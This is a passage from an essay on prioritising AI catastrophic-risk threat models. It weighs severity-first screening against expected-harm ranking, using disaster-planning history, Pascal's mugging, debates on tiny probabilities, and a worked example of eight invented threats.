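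Severity can't fully explain the choice. It would justify including a nuclear bomb in a city, but one of the twelve scenarios was an attack with homemade bombs, which would probably kill far fewer people than a large earthquake. The memory of September 2001 is a more likely explanation. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people. The planners had included hurricanes, but only in one of the fifteen places on their list.

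The officials responsible reasonably defended the scenarios as the smallest set that would test the whole range of emergency work, not as a forecast. Most of the abilities tested, such as treating large numbers of injured people or keeping radios working, are useful after both attacks and storms. This defence works less well for an AI company's threat models, because testing whether a model helps with nerve gas reveals little about its ability to break into a power grid.

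Smallpox is a harder case. It killed about three in ten people it infected, and health authorities declared it eradicated in 1980. After the attacks of 2001, US officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might have obtained the virus. The government signed a $428 million contract for new vaccine. In December 2002 President Bush announced that about half a million members of the armed forces would be vaccinated, and the government planned to offer the vaccine to a similar number of civilian health workers as a first step. He also said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

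About 39,000 civilians had accepted the smallpox vaccine by the end of 2003, less than 8% of the target. Some people developed heart inflammation after vaccination. Three died of heart attacks, which doctors couldn't firmly link to the vaccine. Many local health departments complained that the campaign took staff away from other work. Nobody attacked with smallpox, and inspectors found no stocks of the virus in Iraq after the invasion.

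The absence of an attack doesn't prove that the campaign was a mistake. Its defenders could cite a January 2003 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which Samuel Bozzette and colleagues calculated that vaccinating most of the country's health workers would kill about 25 people. They found that it would still save lives overall if the chance of a major attack through airports was above 0.2%. For a small attack on one building, the chance would have to be above 22%.

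Officials only needed to know whether the chance of a large attack was above or below one in 500, and they couldn't have worked out that threshold if somebody hadn't first modelled the threat. This supports a severity-first approach to triage. Smallpox was severe and plausible enough to study, and likelihood became essential at the next stage, when the government had to decide whether to vaccinate healthy people, although the public never saw an estimate of it.

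### Filling in the dull combinations

Those who favour severity first have a reply to the argument about vividness. A team can reduce the bias by listing threats according to a fixed scheme instead of writing down whatever comes to mind. Mengesha and colleagues do this for four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each they choose three yes-or-no features. The features for biological threats are whether somebody intends the harm, whether the user is authorised to use the AI system in that way, and whether a few people or many have access to it. That gives

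2 × 2 × 2 = 8

combinations, and the analysts look for a scenario for each. If several scenarios fit the same combination, they keep the more severe one.

The scheme makes a team consider unexciting cases, such as an accident in which an authorised scientist uses an AI system that few others can access. Three of the US planners' 15 scenarios were accidents or natural disasters. If the planners had divided their scenarios evenly between deliberate and unintended emergencies, there would have been seven or eight.

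But an even spread is also a guess about likelihood, and often a poor one. If one of the eight combinations accounts for nine-tenths of the danger, it still gets only one-eighth of the scenarios. Someone also has to choose the features. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen differently, but think their method has the advantage of making the bias visible. Their library has 28 scenarios, so a company that can build only five threat models would still have to choose among them. A systematic list reduces the influence of vivid stories on what the team considers, but has less effect on what it picks.

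### The mugger who promises a quadrillion happy days

The third argument comes from philosophy, and it begins as a problem for people who do take probability into account. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the French mathematician Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Multiplying the chance by the reward gives

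1/10,000,000,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 = 100

Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days for the price of one, and he hands over the wallet.

The calculation works only because Pascal thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and because his doubts don't grow with the size of the promise. Earlier in the story, when the mugger offers money, Pascal's doubts do grow. He gives a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. If a promise becomes less believable faster than it becomes more generous, the mugger can't persuade Pascal by promising more.

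Even an honest analyst could do the same to a triage team. Suppose the analyst describes a way for an AI system to prevent a trillion future people from living, and the team puts the chance at one in a billion per year. The expected harm is 1,000 lives a year, far more than the 30 deaths a year that the pessimist expects from the blackout. A team that ranks threats by expected harm would have to model the trillion-life scenario first, unless it lowers the probability further.

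A team that screens by severity alone is in a worse position than Pascal, who could have refused if the promise had been smaller or his doubts greater. The team never considers how doubtful a story is, so it can't reject one for being implausible and ends up modeling whichever threat is described as the largest disaster.

A plausibility test would stop Bostrom's mugger, who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and offers no causal path. It might not stop the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, because every step of that mugger's argument could pass. The argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny but real chance that an everyday action affects it.

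One answer, from Hiller and Hasan, is that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if keeping the wallet might bring many other equally unlikely rewards. He thinks about the mugger's reward only because the mugger mentioned it. Similarly, a team that spends weeks on a bizarre scenario might have used that time to discover another, equally bizarre danger. If no evidence favours either, the two possibilities roughly cancel out. This is a good reason to require evidence for a threat as well as a story, since evidence can show that one danger is more likely than the other.

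### Treating very small chances as zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, has a more drastic solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of what is at stake. He draws this lesson partly from a much older puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings:

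½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected winnings have no limit, so someone who maximises them should pay any price to play. But the player wins $4 or less three times out of four, so anyone who follows this advice will very probably end up poor. Monton answers the possible defence that the gains average out over enough games by saying that people live only once and don't have time for that many.

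Monton has to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored, and philosophers haven't found a natural place to draw the line. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an early attempt by the French naturalist Buffon, who noted in 1777 that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, although the odds are about one in 10,000. Buffon concluded that people may disregard anything that unlikely. The mathematician Condorcet preferred a threshold of one in 144,768. Monton leaves the threshold "subjective within reason", according to *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a forum post about the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work.

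Buffon worked out his one-in-10,000 figure for one man's private worries. A company whose AI system has hundreds of millions of users can't assume that a risk of that size to each user will never matter.

A second objection is that many small chances can add up. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people have a large number of cheap defences that will each probably fail. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and each has a one-in-20,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

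1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each defence separately would launch none of them and lose a 99% chance of saving the planet. Companies could make the same mistake with threat models. Each model may have only a slim chance of preventing a catastrophe, even though the companies' work as a whole has a good chance.

It may also matter where the small number comes from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low chances in the world itself, such as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row, from low confidence in a claim about how the world works, such as the claim that the mugger has magic powers. Many speculative AI threats are of the second kind, because the doubt is about whether they are possible at all. A team could round the probability of such a threat down to zero for now and return to it when new evidence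 appears. It should be more careful with a tiny number from a long calculation, because the chance of an error in the calculation may be much larger than the number itself.

### Why some philosophers refuse to round down

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that ignoring tiny probabilities causes worse problems than accepting them. "Fanaticism" here is a technical term for the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however small, a gamble with that probability of winning is better if the prize is large enough. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states a version for disasters, that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of something terrible enough is worse.

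One of Wilkinson's arguments goes in small steps. Saving one life for certain seems worse than a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. That seems worse than a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. If each trade is an improvement, so is the whole series, even though after about 14 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to refuse one of the trades, which means accepting that at some point no increase in the number of lives makes up for a minute loss of probability.

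A cut-off in triage has just this effect. Suppose a team drops every threat with a yearly chance below one in a million.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 in a million | 10,000 | 0.01 | Keep |
| B | 0.99 in a million | 1 billion | 990 | Drop |

Nobody can measure AI risks precisely enough to tell those two probabilities apart, yet the team drops the threat with nearly 100,000 times the expected deaths. A probability cut-off that falls as severity rises, like Farmer's curve for nuclear accidents, would avoid this.

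Another response is that extra lives count for less and less once the numbers are enormous. Wilkinson objects that the right choice could then depend on irrelevant facts. If the value of saving more people depends on how much good the world already contains, someone deciding between two charities today might first need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

He admits that fanaticism is very counterintuitive, but he doesn't think intuition is a good guide here. In one study he cites, jurors were just as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. He suggests that people who can't feel that difference shouldn't put much trust in their feelings about even smaller probabilities.

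The dispute is far from settled. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every view has at least one of three serious problems. It may be reckless, letting tiny chances of huge payoffs decide everything. It may be timid, refusing a far larger payoff because the chance of getting it is slightly lower. Or it may rank options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C.

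None of these positions supports ignoring probability altogether. Monton needs to know whether a probability is small enough to ignore, and Wilkinson needs to know how small it is, because that determines how large the prize has to be. Wilkinson also assumes, as almost everyone does, that if two gambles offer the same prize, the one with the better chance of winning is better. By the same reasoning, the more likely of two equally deadly pandemics is the more serious threat. Screening by severity ignores this difference, whether or not a plausibility test comes first.

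Supporters of severity first can avoid Pascal's mugging by using severity only as a threshold. If all harms above a few thousand deaths count equally, an analyst can't raise a threat's priority by claiming it would kill a trillion people. But the team then ignores the difference between a terrible accident and human extinction. Many more threats will also tie, and the team will have to ask which of them are more likely.

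## Four screening rules compared on one set of threats

Ranking threats by expected harm covers the most danger when a team's estimates are right, but a rule that puts severity first can do much better if the team has badly underestimated a rare catastrophe. An invented example shows how large the underestimate has to be.

A team has listed eight threats and has room to model four.

| Threat | Deaths if it happens | Estimated yearly chance | Expected deaths per year |
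|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 million | 0.00002 | 200 |
| C | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.015 | 150 |
| E | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| F | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| G | 100,000 | 0.003 | 300 |
| H | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

Nobody can describe a causal path to C, so it fails a plausibility test. The other seven pass. The choice of rule matters because the worse threats on this list are generally less likely. If the worst threats were also the most likely, every rule would lead to the same four threats.

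Each rule's score is the total expected deaths from the four threats that a team using that rule would model. The last column gives the score if F is 100 times more likely than the team thinks.

| Rule | Threats modelled | Score if estimates are right | Score if F is 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A, G, B, D | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Severity after a cut-off at 0.0001 | A, G, D, E | 1,550 | 1,550 |
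| Severity after a plausibility test | F, B, A, G | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| Severity only | F, C, B, A | 1,210 | 2,200 |

With correct estimates, the plausibility test improves on severity alone by 300, because removing C makes room for G. This brings its result close to the cut-off's.

The cut-off rule's score depends heavily on where the team sets the cut-off. At 0.00001, the team keeps B and makes the same choice as under expected harm. At 0.002, it drops A as well, models G, D, E and H, and covers only 600 expected deaths. A team that doesn't trust its probabilities would have trouble knowing which cut-off was safe.

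All eight threats together account for about 1,810 expected deaths a year, so even screening by severity alone covers two-thirds of the total. That share makes the rule look better than it would in practice, because a real team doesn't know which threats are missing from its list. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

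### How wrong the estimate for F has to be

If F is actually 100 times more likely than estimated, its expected deaths rise from 10 to 1,000 a year. The team doesn't know this, so it chooses the same threats as before. The two severity rules now do better than the other two because both include F.

To find the break-even point, let *k* be the number of times by which F is likelier than the estimate. The other three threats under severity only contribute about 1,200, and those under the plausibility test contribute 1,500. Setting each total equal to the 1,650 from expected harm gives

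severity only: 1,200 + 10*k* = 1,650, so *k* = 45

severity after a plausibility test: 1,500 + 10*k* = 1,650, so *k* = 15

The second figure comes from comparing F with D. The plausibility rule and expected harm choose the same threats, except that the plausibility rule includes F and expected harm includes D. F has 10 expected deaths and D has 150, so F would be the better choice only if it were more than 15 times likelier.

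Errors of 15 or 45 times are quite believable for a threat like F. The two analysts of the blackout differed by a factor of 150, and they were discussing a much more ordinary event. But the estimate could also be too high. If F is 100 times less likely than the team thinks, a team that modelled it loses about 10 more expected deaths a year. If F is 100 times likelier, the same team gains 990. When the team considers these two errors equally probable, the average for F is

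0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 500

If the team used this average to rank threats by expected harm, it would put F second, just behind A. It missed F only because it used a single best guess instead. So the example is partly an argument for calculating expected harm better, but to do that the team has to know how unreliable its guess is.

### One more far-fetched threat

Now somebody adds threat I, which has a one in 10 billion chance per year of killing 500 million people. Its expected deaths are 0.05 a year, and it has no causal path. People can always invent another such threat, which was the earlier objection to severity-only screening.

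Under severity only, the team now models F, I, C and B. It drops A, which accounts for more than half of all expected deaths, and its score falls from 1,210 to about 210. F would have to be 145 times as likely as estimated for this choice to do as well as choosing by expected harm. One more threat like F would also push out B and leave the team with a score near zero.

A plausibility test that removes both C and I keeps the score at 1,510. However, reviewers might well remove F too, since one in 100 million per year sounds far-fetched even when every step is possible. The team would then pick B, A, G and D, as it would under expected harm. It would score 1,650 both with the original estimates and if F were 100 times more likely, so it would lose the protection against a bad estimate.

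The rule's advantage therefore depends on whether reviewers can reject C and I but keep F. The team loses A if they accept too many threats and loses F if they are too strict.

### Costs, values and overlaps

The example assumes that every threat takes the same amount of work to model. If B took twice as much as the others, it would fill two of the four places. The team would do better to model D and E instead, which together have 250 expected deaths compared with B's 200.

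It also gives every expected death the same value. Some people think a disaster with a billion deaths is worse than a million separate disasters with 1,000 deaths each, for example because society might never recover. If they count each death in F as more than 15 times as bad as one in D, they should prefer F even if the team's estimate is right. The same factor of 15 can come from either an error about probability or a view about what matters.

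A less obvious assumption is that each threat model helps with only one threat. Suppose A and B are both biological, and the work on A also covers 80% of B. Modelling B then covers only 40 more expected deaths, so the team should model E instead. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) describes the related problem that working down a ranked list fails to get the greatest benefit for the money when the benefits of different safety measures are uncertain but correlated. For example, two threat models might depend on the same test, and both would be useless if the test were flawed. Cox recommends choosing the whole set at once, as an investor chooses a portfolio. That takes more information than a triage team usually has, but the team can at least check its final four for obvious duplication.

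### Choosing for variety

In capability-based planning, planners choose a varied set of threats without considering how likely each one is. Mengesha and colleagues, whose version is for governments, select scenarios "to maximize variance" across the yes-or-no features described earlier. These features depend on the type of crisis, and for loss of control they are whether few or many people have access to the AI system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the system has improved itself.

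The scenarios are only the first half of the method. Next comes a list of 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a dangerous model's deployment. For each capability and scenario, assessors ask:

- whether the scenario creates a need for the capability;
- whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation;
- whether the response would fail without it;
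- how well it would work, and how much damage it would do.

A government then applies a decision rule, which might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or those with no substitute in the worst scenarios. In a small pilot, most rules ranked much the same capabilities near the top, including mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result held up, a government could start preparing before agreeing on any probabilities. But the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on the ranking.

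The method is less suited to choosing threat models. Suppose the team sorts its eight threats into groups by whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI system acts without human approval, then models the most severe threat in each group.

| | A person approves the key action | The AI system acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A, **B**, G | **D**, E |
| Unintended | **H** | C, **F** |

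The four threats in bold cover only 410 expected deaths, because A and G are in the same group as B. Different features might give a much better result, but the team cannot tell in advance which features to use.

Variety works better when work on one threat carries over to others in its group. If a threat model covers a share *t* of the other threats in its group, the varied set covers 410 + 1,400*t* expected deaths and the expected-harm set covers 1,650 + 100*t*. The varied set therefore covers more only when *t* is above about 0.95. General emergency capabilities may approach that level, as with the US planning scenarios, but threat models rarely will.

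*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines variety with likelihood. Its procedure divides cyber threats by attacker, target and type of attack, so that analysts consider many combinations. They then narrow the list by plausibility and, where records exist, by how common each kind of attack has been. They also look for attacks that only became possible with AI, which partly makes up for the lack of records on new threats.

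### Reserving a place for the worst case

A team could fill three places by expected harm and reserve the fourth for the most severe remaining threat that passes the plausibility test. On this list, it would model A, G, B and F. Ranking by severity after a plausibility test selects the same four, so the scores are again 1,510 and 2,500.

The difference appears when the plausibility test fails. If reviewers wrongly let both C and I through, the score depends on how many places the team has reserved for severity.

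| Places reserved for severity | Threats modelled | Score with original estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, G, B, F | 1,510 |
| 2 | A, G, F, I | 1,310 |
| 3 | A, F, I, C | 1,010 |
| 4 | F, I, C, B | 210 |

If the team reserves one place, it can lose at most D's 150 expected deaths, even if the place goes to a threat that could never happen. That is a modest loss in return for protection against a large error about F. The reserved place doesn't help if reviewers reject F at the start, and it covers only one such threat. A team with several candidates as severe as F would have to choose among them by likelihood or rotate the place from year to year.

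The UK government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office had similarly written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk on Britain's national list. One such risk is a national power cut, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates as catastrophic but unlikely. But the government excludes highly unlikely extremes from its scenarios, so a threat like F would probably never get a plan.

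### How bands can put the wrong threat first

Broad bands would save the team from arguing about exact probabilities, but badly designed ones can reverse the ranking. Wisakanto and colleagues define six severity bands and nine likelihood bands, and a table that converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Over one year, E gets level 7 and A gets level 6, although A has ten times as many expected deaths as E. B, D, F and G also get level 6, although A has 100 times as many expected deaths as F.

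This happens because the severity bands are wide. One runs from 40,000 deaths to 3.5 million, nearly a 90-fold range, and the likelihood bands add another factor of ten. A's probability is also on the border between two likelihood bands. If an assessor puts it in the lower band, A drops to level 5, behind five other threats, and the team misses it.

Wisakanto and colleagues designed the table to summarise finished assessments, so using it for triage is unfair to them. In their own mixed procedure, assessors use a rough sense of severity to decide which pathways to examine first, and estimate likelihoods afterwards. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

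Many such tables share this problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are less frequent, as on this list. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example in which a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour would rank below a single weekly leak of 10 pounds under a US military standard, even though the smaller leaks total 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper would replace such tables with numerical ranges.

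Equal bands on both scales avoid much of the trouble. The team can round each death toll and probability down to a power of ten and multiply:

A: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

B: 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100

D, E and G also come to 100, F and H to 10, and C to less than 1. A takes the first place. If severity breaks the tie for the other three places, they go to B, G and D, so the team picks the same four threats as it did with exact numbers. These estimates only had to be right to within a factor of ten. F is still left out, so bands make the ranking easier but don't protect the team from a 100-fold error. For that, the team also needs the reserved place.

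The British register has a different weakness. Officials can't use its likelihood bands to choose between very unlikely threats, because the lowest band covers everything below 0.2% over the two or five years they consider. B and F would both fall into it, though B is 2,000 times more likely. The wide band does mean that officials don't have to argue about very small numbers.

### Keeping track of what was dropped

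Under any of the rules, the team can write down why it dropped each threat and what would change its mind. If it ranks by expected harm, the last threat it keeps is D, with 150 expected deaths, so a dropped threat should replace D once its expected deaths exceed 150. Dividing 150 by a dropped threat's death toll gives the probability above which it should replace D.

| Dropped threat | Estimated yearly chance | Chance needed to replace D |
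|---|---|---|
| E | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| H | 0.5 | 1.5 (impossible) |
| F | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6.7 million |
| C | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 670,000 |
| I | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |

H would stay excluded at any likelihood, unless the team has misjudged its severity. E is the closest to being included, but a small error in its estimate would do little harm. The exclusion of F is the most worrying, because its estimate is so unreliable and the loss could be so large. A reviewer can see this from the table without accepting any of the team's estimates.

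Few companies publish anything like it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on documenting why they exclude risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, scored more than 10%. The developer Cohere rejects nuclear and radiological threats and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". By that standard, a company would drop F because nobody had studied it properly, even though poor evidence is the reason its estimate might be wrong by a factor of 100. Still, outsiders can dispute Cohere's reason because it is published.

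A written reason can also include the conditions for reopening the case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessment and to spend less time debating precise probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their scenarios at signposts agreed in advance. They also warn that disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. A useful trigger is therefore something people can check, such as a particular test result.

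Suppose the team's figure for F came from two steps, a one-in-1,000 chance that an AI system gains a certain ability within the year and a one-in-100,000 chance of the disaster if it does. A test that finds the ability removes the first factor:

1 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

F would then have ten times as many expected deaths as A, and the team should model it at once. But with no threat model for F, the team may have no test for the ability. The trigger works only if the ability would show up in tests for A, B, G or D, or in reports from outside the company. Otherwise the team has to run a simple test for the ability, even though it has dropped the threat. Companies would also have to act on surprising results. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies scores of 10% or less for promising to update their risk models with what they learn from red-teaming, in which testers try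 to make a system misbehave.
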